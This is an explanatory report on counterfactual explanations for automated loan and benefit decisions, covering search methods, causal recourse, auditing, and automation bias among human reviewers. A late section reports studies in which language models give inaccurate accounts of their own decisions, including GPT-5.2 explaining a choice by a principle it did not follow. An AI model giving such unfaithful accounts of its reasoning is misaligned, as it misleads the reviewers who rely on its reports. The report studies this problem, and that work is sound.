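A counterfactual can respect all these limits and still describe a person who could hardly exist. In an extreme version of this problem, the same kind of search can find barely noticeable changes to a photograph that make an image classifier give it a completely different label. Wachter and colleagues attribute this to the altered images falling slightly outside the range of real ones, and warn that a counterfactual has to be possible as well as close.

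One remedy is to take values from real cases. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called NiCE, which finds the most similar case with the other outcome and copies its values into the refused file step by step. Suppose the most similar approved borrower also has two missed payments, with an income of 2,900 euros, a debt ratio of 26 per cent and 36 months at the address. Copying the income raises the applicant's score to 307. Copying the debt ratio as well raises it to 325, so she would get the loan without having to stay longer at her address.

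Each of these values belongs to a real borrower, but there may be no real borrower with this combination. Ezzeddine and colleagues check for this with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild typical records. If it rebuilds a counterfactual badly, the counterfactual probably doesn't resemble the data.

### Exact search

When any of these searches finds nothing, a working change may still exist. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, solved this problem for linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed number and add up the results. The invented lender's formula is of this kind, apart from the cap on months at the address. Their method solves:

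minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

Here a is a change to the file, cost(a; x) is how hard that change is for this person, and A(x) is the set of changes the person could make. The method gives each input a grid of allowed values and passes the problem to an integer programming solver, software that searches for the best combination of discrete choices. The solver returns either the easiest change that works or a proof that no allowed change works. In the experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second per person.

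Suppose the applicant could earn up to 500 euros more, lower her debt ratio by up to 10 points and stay at her address for another 36 months. These changes would add 25, 20 and 18 points to her score, so none is enough alone, but any two together are. If she could earn only 100 euros more and lower her debt ratio by only 2 points, all three changes together would add 27 points, which is not enough. The solver would then prove that she had no recourse within those limits.

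This proof depends on the allowed changes being realistic. In one experiment, Ustun and colleagues treated everything except age and number of dependants as changeable. One of the resulting lists of changes, for a 28-year-old, included having one fewer late payment, which the person could at best wait for.

The difficulty of a change can be measured in percentiles. A difficulty of 0.25 means that the person must move at least one input by 25 percentiles, for example from the median income to the top quarter. In a test on data about 30,000 credit card customers, varying a setting that controls how many inputs the model uses had little effect on its accuracy. But the median difficulty for people with recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people lost all recourse. The cause was an input that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted. Replacing it with one for recent defaults would let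 people recover from an old default.

### What no method can guarantee

Exact search is quick for the lender because its formula is simple. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, January 2026) proves that for three other kinds of model, no fast method can guarantee even a roughly good answer. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The three kinds, all with yes/no inputs, are neural networks with a single hidden layer, models that average many decision trees, and models that classify a case by its nearest neighbours.

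No software supplier can guarantee that a fast method for these models will always bring the weighted sum that Wachter and colleagues minimise to within twice its lowest possible value. Nor can a supplier guarantee a factor of a thousand, or even one that grows exponentially with the size of the model. Artelt and colleagues show that a method with any of these guarantees would also quickly solve 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about whether a set of yes/no values can meet a long list of conditions at once. A fast solution to 3-SAT would mean that P = NP, which most experts think is false, though nobody has proved it.

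Fast exact methods do exist for linear models with a threshold, for single decision trees, and for models in which raising an input can only push the result in one direction. How hard the problem is for inputs that can take any value in a range, such as income, is largely an open question. The theorems also describe the worst case as models grow. A model with 20 yes/no inputs has about a million possible files, and a computer can try them all, but one with 60 has more than a billion billion. Artelt and colleagues suggest that researchers look for a reasonable counterfactual instead of the closest one, since approximate searches often give useful answers.

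A reviewer can confirm with a single run of the model that a particular change would have led to approval, so an organisation can honestly tell an applicant this. Calling it "the smallest change" is a much stronger claim. For models written as known logical formulas, *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) shows that checking whether a change works is quick, but checking that no smaller one exists is so hard that a fast general method is unlikely.

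Their main result, from February 2026, would hold even with unlimited computing time. They list nine properties that people might want from counterfactual explanations, and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. One combination has three requirements:

- The method always gives at least one explanation.
- The explanation contains only values that differ from the person's own.
- Everyone with those values would get a different outcome from this person's.

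An invented benefit system shows why these requirements can't all hold. It pays for a child only if exactly one parent has claimed, and it refuses a family in which both have. If the father had not claimed, this family would have been paid. But "the father has not claimed" does not guarantee payment for every family, because the system pays nothing when neither parent claims. The same is true for the mother, and changing both values would leave neither parent claiming. No other changes are possible, so no explanation meets both of the last two requirements, and a method that always gives an explanation must break one of them.

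All seven impossible combinations include the requirement that there is always an explanation, so a method that can sometimes return none avoids these conflicts. Nearly all existing methods instead give up the guarantee that the explanation holds for other people. The loan applicant would have been approved with one missed payment, but an otherwise identical applicant with an income of 1,400 euros would have had 272 points and been refused. The lender should therefore write "you would have been approved" in its notice, without suggesting that one missed payment is generally acceptable.

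Amgoud and Cooper also describe a stronger kind of explanation, which identifies part of the file that led to the refusal and guarantees a different outcome whatever values replace it. The lender can't give this applicant one, because any figure in her file could be replaced with a worse one and she would still be refused.

### Comparing the required change between groups

The size of the required change can also show whether a system makes approval harder to reach for one group than another. Suppose an auditor applies three changes to every refused applicant in two groups and counts how many would then be approved. The figures are invented:

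| Change | Points gained | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 euros more income | 20 | 60% | 30% |
| Debt ratio 15 points lower | 30 | 75% | 45% |
| 800 euros more income | 40 | 90% | 65% |

Ezzeddine and colleagues adapt two measures of this kind from earlier audits. "Equal effectiveness" measures whether similar shares of both groups can get approval through the available changes. Here the best single change works for 90% of group A and 65% of group B. "Equal choice of recourse" counts the changes that work for at least a set share of each group. If that share is 60%, group A has three options and group B has one.

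Ustun and colleagues trained one model on people of all ages and another on data that left out people under 35. The median young adult had to move some input by at least 66 percentiles to get approval from the second model, compared with 14 for the first. Both models approved the same share of people, so a stricter threshold does not explain the difference. In another test, on 1,000 German credit records, the required changes differed between men and women even though the model did not use gender as an input.

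That second test compared men and women with the same actual repayment outcome and similar predicted risk. An auditor should do the same, because one group may need larger changes only since more of its refused members are poor risks. The size of a gap also depends on how effort is measured, as an extra 760 euros is a 32% rise for someone earning 2,400 euros but a 16% rise for someone earning 4,800. A gap could also come from the search, if it finds worse answers for a small group with few similar cases in the data. Exact search rules this out where the model allows it.

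Ezzeddine and colleagues train software to produce explanations that are equally useful to both groups. They start from a model they have already trained to be fair, because equally useful explanations could otherwise hide an unfair model. An auditor should therefore measure the gap in usefulness before anyone adjusts the explanations to remove it.

### What access each method needs

*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With queries alone, a reviewer can submit a changed file and see the result. With gradients, the reviewer also learns how much a slight change in each input would move the score. With full access, the reviewer can see everything inside the model, such as the lender's 40 points per missed payment or every branch of a decision tree.

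| Method | Access to the model | Other information needed | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying changes by hand or with a search program | Queries | None | That a particular change works |
| The 2017 method | Gradients | The spread of each input | A change that works, though perhaps not the smallest |
| DiCE in its original form | Gradients | The spread of each input and any limits on changes | Several different changes that work |
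| NiCE | Queries | Records of real cases and their outcomes | A change built from real values |
| Integer programming | The full formula of a linear model | The allowed changes and their costs | The cheapest allowed change, or proof that none exists |

Queries can partly replace gradients. The reviewer moves each input slightly up and down and records how the score responds. With 20 inputs, each step takes 40 runs of the model, so a search of 5,000 steps, the most that Mothilal and colleagues allow, would take 200,000 runs. This is practical on the organisation's own test copy, but probably not through a supplier that charges for each score. The method also works poorly for decision trees, because a slight change to an input usually leaves the score unchanged. Other query-only methods generate many changed files, keep the most promising and vary those again.

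*On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) recommends using the model's internals whenever they are available, because finding good counterfactuals through queries alone can be very difficult. According to *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), research on explanations has favoured methods that need only queries, even though people who explain a model are more likely to have full access to it than people who attack one. A lender that built its own model has no technical reason to restrict its reviewer to queries, but one that bought its scores may be unable to offer anything more.

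Organisations have a stronger reason to limit what applicants see. An applicant who is told "760 euros more income or a debt ratio 19 points lower" can work out that the lender treats one point of debt ratio as equal to 40 euros of income, and a few more explanations would expose the rest of the formula. Ustun and colleagues suggest estimating how many explanations an outsider would need to reconstruct the model, so that the organisation can judge the risk and choose safeguards.

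## When a counterfactual misleads

The nearest change the refused applicant could act on was raising her income to 3,160 euros. That answer is correct for the lender's formula, but if she took it as advice, she would aim for a higher income than she needs, and even that income may no longer be enough when she reapplies.

### Features that move together

The search raised her income and held her debt ratio at 35 per cent. But she pays 840 euros a month on her debts, and a raise would not change that. At an income of 3,160 euros, a ratio of 35 per cent would mean payments of 1,106 euros, so the search in effect added to her debts as it raised her income.

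If the payments stay at 840 euros and I is her monthly income, her debt ratio is 84,000/I per cent and her score is

300 + 0.05 × I − 2 × 84,000/I − 80 + 12

Setting this equal to 320 and multiplying by 20 × I gives I² − 1,760 × I − 3,360,000 = 0. The positive solution is about 2,913.3, so 2,914 euros is enough. She needs a raise of 514 euros, not 760.

The lender can get this right without a theory about her life, because it defines the debt ratio as payments divided by income. It only has to change the raw income and recalculate the features derived from it, rather than changing one feature alone. A reviewer who suspects that the recorded income is wrong should test it the same way.

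Other links depend on what the applicant does. A better-paid job might require a car, or a move that resets her months at the address:

| What happens to the rest of her file | Lowest income that gets the loan |
|---|---|
| Her debt ratio stays at 35 per cent | 3,160 euros |
| Her debt payments stay at 840 euros | 2,914 euros |
| She takes out a car loan that adds 100 euros to her payments | 3,010 euros |
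| Her payments stay at 840 euros, but she moves home | 3,089 euros |

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) proposed searching for the easiest action instead of the most similar file that would get a different decision. The method uses a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each feature depends on other features and on unrecorded background factors. In the paper's example, a bank approves a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls $25,000 short, so a counterfactual might suggest a salary of $100,000.

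Suppose, though, that people save 30% of their salary. The applicant's savings are then $22,500 from salary plus $2,500 from background factors. The method keeps the $2,500, sets a new salary and recalculates the savings. At a salary of $85,000, the savings become $28,000, which is enough for the loan. The applicant therefore needs a raise of only $10,000, rather than the $25,000 raise given in the counterfactual.

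Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features in a counterfactual will in general produce the file it describes only if those features affect no others. Effects on other features can also work against the applicant. In Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim's *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), a lender approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. Someone with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 needs a raise of 0.5 if their spending stays the same. If they spend a share α of every extra unit they earn, they need a raise of 0.5/(1 − α). At α = 0.8 that is 2.5, five times as much, and if they spend the whole raise, no raise is enough.

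Background factors can also change between applications. Plečko and colleagues compare a second loan application to a student's second attempt at an exam. The student has the same ability as before and has followed the advice to attend office hours, but may have slept worse. Because of such changes, even a lender with a correct causal model could give only a probability that the second application will succeed.

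A correct causal model is also hard to identify, because several can fit the same data. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage lender that cannot tell from its data whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each assumption fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt works under either assumption but takes slightly more effort.

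Such a safe action does not always exist. Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 refused people with 20 features each. When they required advice to work under every causal model that fitted, they found advice for 341 people, and it would have worked for 251 of them. Relaxing the requirement let them find advice for 436 people, but it would have worked for only 184. A lender that relaxes this requirement to advise more people could therefore help fewer.

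For the loan, the most defensible approach is to calculate the debt ratio exactly and state the remaining assumptions in the notice, which would say that 2,914 euros is enough if the applicant's debt payments stay at 840 euros and she does not move.

### Whether the advice holds nearby

People who follow a counterfactual rarely end up with exactly the file it describes. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account, whom a bank advises to increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn more, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. By then her age and income will have changed along with her balance. Whether her plan works depends on the first two of these properties, and whether the same advice would help people like her depends on the third:

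- **Monotonicity:** the outcome stays favourable when a feature moves further in the same direction. With $20,000 in the account, she would still get the loan.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** every feature has a lower and an upper limit, possibly infinite, with the counterfactual strictly between them, and the system approves every file within those limits.
- **Stability around the input:** there are also limits around the applicant's present file. The system refuses every file within them, and the same change would turn each of those refusals into an approval.

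The smallest change that would get an applicant approved is usually the least stable, because it only just brings her to the threshold. If she earns 2,914 euros and a higher interest rate raises her debt payments from 840 to 870 euros, she scores 318 points and the lender refuses her again.

Günther and colleagues propose that organisations add the limits to the explanation, on an "explanation card". The invented lender could advise an income of 3,000 euros, which would give the applicant 326 points. On the card, the lender could then promise to approve her as long as she earns more than 2,950 euros, pays less than 870 euros a month on her debts, stays at her address and misses no more payments. Even at the edge of those limits, she would have just over 320 points. She has to earn 86 euros a month more than the minimum to get this margin.

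Their own loan card comes from a decision tree trained on old German credit data, with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM). The applicant has no savings, and the card advises her to open a savings account and build it up to 100 DM. It says any amount above 100 DM would also work, provided that she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependents might. The card also says that similar applicants, those younger than 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings, would get the same refusal and advice.

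The checking-account condition shows why the card is useful. Someone who goes to a bank to open a savings account could easily open a checking account on the same visit, and a plain counterfactual would not have warned her against it. A second card, for a model that predicts income, advises a person with a bachelor's degree to get a master's and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. That advice is valid only if the person's education stops at a master's, so a doctorate might invalidate it.

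To guarantee such limits, the organisation has to know how the model treats every file within them. This is easy for a decision tree, which gives the same result to all files that meet the same conditions. The conditions that lead to approval set the limits around the counterfactual. To set the limits around the present file, Günther and colleagues start with the conditions that led to the refusal and keep only the files that the suggested change would move into the approval region. Most neural networks have no such conditions to read off. Testing a thousand files within the limits would provide good evidence, but would not prove that the next one would be approved.

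Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative if the model could be any continuous function. Such a function can pass through any finite set of points, so knowing that one particular file would be approved does not rule out any outcome for the next hundred files. Monotonicity alone does not help. Either kind of stability makes the counterfactual informative, but the proof accepts limits of any width, so an explanation that holds only for incomes between 3,159 and 3,161 euros would qualify. The organisation therefore has to publish the limits, and someone has to judge whether a real applicant could stay within them. Günther and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether the cards reduce misunderstandings.

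### When the system changes

An explanation card covers changes in the applicant's file, but not changes in the lender's system. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays 2,942 euros, which gives her 322 points, but the lender has meanwhile raised its threshold to 330. It refuses her again, although its explanation was true when she received it. Even the 326 points she would have reached by following the card would be too few. She would now need to earn 3,059 euros.

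Retraining is harder to anticipate than a new threshold, because it can change the effect of every input. "Robust" search methods look for input changes that are likely to still work after such updates. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compares six of these methods and two ordinary ones under eight kinds of model change, using neural networks trained on four data sets. The ranking of the methods depended on the kind of change. Some methods guarantee that their advice will still work after small adjustments to the numbers inside a model, but in these tests the guarantees were little help in predicting what happens after retraining. A high robustness score can also mislead on its own, because a method can get one by recommending very large changes or by giving no advice in difficult cases.

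Robust advice puts the burden of the lender's updates on the applicant. To be safe against a threshold of 330, she would have to earn 145 euros a month more than the current minimum, even if the lender never raises its threshold. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proposes sharing this burden through model multiplicity, the fact that several models can predict about equally well. The lender could, for example, choose an update that keeps most of its earlier advice valid. A simpler solution is to promise to approve anyone who meets the stated conditions within a year. The lender would take on some extra risk, but only for a limited time and for applicants whose files it has already seen.

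Applicants who follow advice can make it obsolete. Suppose the lender tells thousands of people to stay at their address. Long residence used to indicate a settled life, but now it partly indicates that someone followed the lender's advice. When the lender retrains its model on these borrowers, it may find that long residence predicts repayment less well and cut the points for each month from 0.5 to 0.2. Someone who stayed for 60 months would then get 12 points instead of 30.

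*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) tests whether advice stays valid under this effect. Advice from both ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse often did not, because both methods can recommend changing features that predict the outcome without causing it. Causal recourse correctly predicts how an action will change the rest of the applicant's file, but it still aims to improve the score rather than the applicant's ability to repay.

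In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who open dummy credit card accounts to improve their credit scores. They propose designing the model and the advice together, and looking for a model that would not change if the lender retrained it on people who had followed its advice. On real and partly simulated credit data, this reduced the incentive to game the system. Their proof that repeated retraining leads to such a model covers linear models and requires that people respond only moderately to the advice. It also requires knowing which features affect repayment, which is at least as hard to establish as the link between savings and debt.

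### Choosing among true answers

The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with one missed payment fewer, with an income of 2,914 euros, or with debt payments of 384 euros a month instead of 840. The first answer might prompt her to check her payment history, the second to look for a better job, and the third to pay off a loan. If one of the missed payments was another woman's and was recorded in her file by mistake, only the first answer is likely to lead her to the error. A lender that also sells debt consolidation loans has a commercial reason to give her the third.

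Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual explanation and find that nearly all existing tools produce only one, a set of new values that would change the outcome in a particular case. Even this type can give several answers for the same case. In their example, a system suggests an outing based on the weather and a friend's favourite activity. It suggests the cinema on a freezing day for a friend who likes reading. It would have suggested the mountains if the friend had liked skiing, or the beach if the day had been hot. Someone told only about the skiing learns nothing about the effect of the weather.

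The choice of which variables may change can also conceal discrimination. For example, Wachter and colleagues ran a search for counterfactuals that changed the race of two Black law students. If they had held race fixed, the search could have changed only grades and exam scores. Any counterfactual it found would have been just as true, but would have given the students no reason to suspect that race mattered.

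An organisation can limit its power to choose which counterfactuals applicants receive by fixing its selection rule before it sees any cases and recording the counterfactuals it did not send. The reviewer should get a longer list than the applicant, with every change that would have reversed the decision on its own, including changes to traits that nobody can alter.

### Models built to mislead

An organisation can also influence the explanations through the model itself. Research that Günther and colleagues cite shows that someone can deliberately train a model to have unstable counterfactuals, so that applicants with almost identical files get very different advice. The model's ordinary decisions need not look suspicious.

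An independent auditor can catch a false counterfactual with a single run of the model, but needs further checks to catch one that is true and needlessly demanding. The auditor can search for easier changes with a different method, alter the file slightly to see whether the advice changes sharply, and compare the required changes between groups. The auditor should also confirm that the organisation calculates its explanations from the same model that makes its decisions. An exact search, where practical, can prove that no easier change exists. Otherwise, these checks can expose manipulation but cannot rule it out.

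### When a language model explains itself

Suppose a lender has a language model read each application and decide, then asks it what would have changed its decision. It might reply that it would have approved the loan at an income of 2,800 euros. That reply is newly generated text, and the model may not have evaluated the application at any other income before writing it. To test the reply, the reviewer has to enter the application with an income of 2,800 euros in a new conversation, where the model cannot see its earlier answer, and check whether the model approves the loan.

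Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, did this systematically with seven models. Each task had only two to four inputs. In one, the model predicted from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. The researchers collected each model's answer for every combination of inputs, so they knew the smallest change that would have reversed each answer.

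When asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually named a change that worked but was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 named changes that always worked, but on average they overshot the smallest sufficient change by 16%, 42% and 50% of the data's full range in the three tasks. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it gave the biggest house the data allowed in 46% of cases. Such an answer is correct but doesn't show how small a change would have been enough.

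When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change, the models tended to make changes too small to alter their answers. In the income task, the share of counterfactuals that succeeded fell from 97% to 36% on average. The researchers read 30 samples of one model's written reasoning and found that it measured distances correctly but never included a prediction of the model's own answer to the changed question. Instructing the model to make this prediction raised its success rate in the house price task only from 21% to 23%.

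Larger models are better at finding edits that change their own judgements. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten openly available models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own judgement of it. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Across all the tests, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

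Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the decisive words first and then change only those. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the words that people had marked as important, but they reversed the model's judgement less often than when the model had access to its original answer. An organisation that used this instruction could thus make its explanations more convincing but less accurate, and a reviewer who judged them by how sensible they sounded would prefer the less accurate ones.

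A more favourable result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model to explain its answers in ordinary words, not as counterfactuals. Other language models then predicted how it would answer similar cases, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the share of wrong predictions that the explanation removed:

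(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the result is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five models predicting the next case got it wrong. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, and its explanation was a preference for not intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, even though the numbers were still equal. A reviewer who saw only the first case would have had no reason to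 doubt the explanation.

Newer models have replaced the ones in all three studies, so current error rates may be lower. Reviewers can measure the error rate of the system they are auditing by testing the model's claims on changed files. They should run each changed file several times because the system is partly random.

### A true answer about a bad rule

Suppose the lender deducted 40 points from anyone who applied after midnight. It could truthfully tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she had applied at noon. She could act on this without affecting anything else in her file. The explanation would also hold for many similar applicants, and the lender could promise not to change the rule for a year. None of this would justify the deduction. For that, the lender would need evidence that people who apply at night repay less often, and an argument that it is fair to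 penalize someone who works during the day for applying at night.

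## How well reviewers catch wrong decisions

A reviewer can have the right records, the old version of the software and a correct counterfactual, and still confirm a wrong refusal. One cause is automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners and can lead them to overlook evidence in front of them.

### Experts who follow wrong advice

The EDPS illustrates automation bias with a 2023 study of breast X-rays, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

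| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't transfer directly to hospitals. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI system was simulated. The radiologists in the study also didn't rate the same images without the AI's suggestions, so we can't tell from the table how much of the drop came from the suggestions and how much from harder images.

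A newer pilot study did include unaided readings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers assessed 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less. In the 14 cases where the tool raised a false alarm, however, they correctly cleared more patients than they had alone.

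A loan reviewer could have the same difficulty with warnings. If the lender's software flags estimated values and mismatched account numbers, the reviewer will probably check those entries but may look less carefully at a file with no flags.

Experience seems to help reviewers catch errors, though how much depends on the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans. When the AI reported aneurysms that weren't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

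People may follow advice regardless of its source. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for France's data protection authority, describes an experiment in which bad advice made doctors' diagnoses worse whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Barot suggests the doctors may have been easy to sway because they had not yet formed their own opinion. A reviewer could guard against this by writing down a provisional decision before seeing the system's.

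Reviewers can also trust an algorithm too little. In forecasting experiments that Barot reviews, people who had seen an algorithm make errors tended to prefer human forecasts, even when those forecasts contained up to twice as many errors. A reviewer with this preference would overturn correct decisions.

### Understanding a system and rejecting its errors

Knowing how a system works should help a reviewer catch its errors, but many experiments don't measure whether it does. Some test whether people can predict the system's output, which is evidence that they understand it. Others count how often people follow the system, which is evidence that they trust it. A reviewer could score high on both without ever rejecting a wrong decision.

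Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested counterfactuals on 236 people who estimated house prices with an AI's help. One group got no explanations and another saw how important each feature was. A third got ordinary counterfactuals, and the last got interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values for each feature instead of a single value. The experiment had three stages:

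1. Participants saw the AI's price and its explanation, then estimated the real price. The interval group came significantly closer than the group without explanations. The other two groups did not.
2. Participants saw only the house's features and had to estimate both the real price and the AI's price. No group was significantly better at either.
3. Participants chose between the AI's estimate and their own. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

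Röber and colleagues conclude from the first stage that interval counterfactuals improve understanding of the model. The second stage tested this more directly and found no improvement. The interval group may have learned to make better use of the AI's price without learning how the AI arrived at it. Their greater reliance on the AI was mostly sensible, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the results don't show whether the interval group was better at spotting houses the AI had priced badly.

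An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories. Their choices became less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also cites research showing that simple explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and people have an incentive to get it right. People may also skip the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants had not read every explanation in detail, as the study had assumed they would.

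Reasons to doubt the system may be more useful than reasons to believe it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave people a series of 30 problems with advice from a simulated AI. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Participants answered each problem before seeing the AI's answer and stated confidence, then gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

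Srinivasan and Thomason looked at cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. They defined over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people switched to, and under-reliance as the share of its correct answers that people rejected. Doctors switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

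When trust was above 8, some participants also saw a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong. For the invented loan, it might read, "The score suggests refusal, but one missed payment was matched by name only." Across the three versions of the task, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and raised the accuracy of final answers by 8–20%. They helped less when participants saw them every time, and when the AI was overconfident, they did more harm than good among people with high trust. Forcing people with high trust to wait ten seconds before answering also reduced over-reliance.

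This is good evidence that a well-timed prompt can help people reject errors. But the participants learned the correct answer after every problem, whereas a loan reviewer seldom finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The timing also depended on people reporting their trust, because the researchers could not infer it accurately from behaviour. A lender could more easily require every reviewer to record one reason why the system might be wrong, though reviewers might start doing this without thinking.

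### Whether review reduces discrimination

Several governments rely on human oversight to prevent discrimination by AI. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone, about a third had advice from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest had advice from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

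The researchers warned participants using the discriminatory AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how it weighted each trait. These participants still followed it as often as the other group followed the fair AI. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI it turned into a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

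When the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Advice can therefore make decisions more discriminatory even when people often ignore it. But the discriminatory AI would presumably have done more harm deciding alone, so the experiment does not show that human review is useless.

Money may explain part of the result. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by following either AI than they did with their own choices. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A warning about bias is unlikely to change people's decisions much if their employer rewards them for ignoring it.

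In a smaller experiment with a more encouraging result, Daish, Dix and colleagues (*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, 2026) asked 48 people without professional experience to grant or refuse parole. As in a paired test, defendants of different sexes and ethnicities had the same criminal histories. Participants decided alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. They showed less bias by sex and ethnicity with the charts than when deciding alone.

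The charts may have contributed little, because the AI's recommendations were already balanced by design and adding the charts made decisions only marginally fairer. A random number generator set the bias levels in the charts, so the study tested how people respond to a warning, not whether they can recognise a biased system.

Reviewers can also add bias. Barot describes a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and a colleague in which participants saw an algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending and then gave their own. Participants were less accurate than the algorithm, could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's, and amplified its bias against some defendants. An audit should therefore check both the system's original decisions and the reviewers' changes for bias.

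### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

Experiments leave out much of what affects reviewers at work, such as a backlog or a manager's disapproval. Michigan's unemployment agency offers a rough real-world comparison. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud among people who had claimed benefits. The judgment in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the system worked.

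If an employer's wage records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper, and the system treated a missed deadline as deliberate fraud. It treated certain multiple-choice answers the same way, even when the claimant also said that any false information was unintentional. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, in addition to repaying the overpayment itself.

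The agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that the claimants had not appealed. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the computer had decided 40,195 of them on its own, and the agency reversed 85% of those. The computer had referred the other 22,589 to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those.

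Many accounts give a higher figure, 93%. The Associated Press (2017) traces it to an earlier stage of the review, which covered about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) cites the same rate and reports that claimants waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement. The agency says that in most reversed cases, claimants had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud, so a reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money.

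The agency doesn't explain how it chose the cases it referred to investigators, so we can't conclude that the investigators halved the error rate. *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), another agency announcement, says the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. People the agency could reach may have differed from those who never answered, and their answers may have helped as much as the investigators did.

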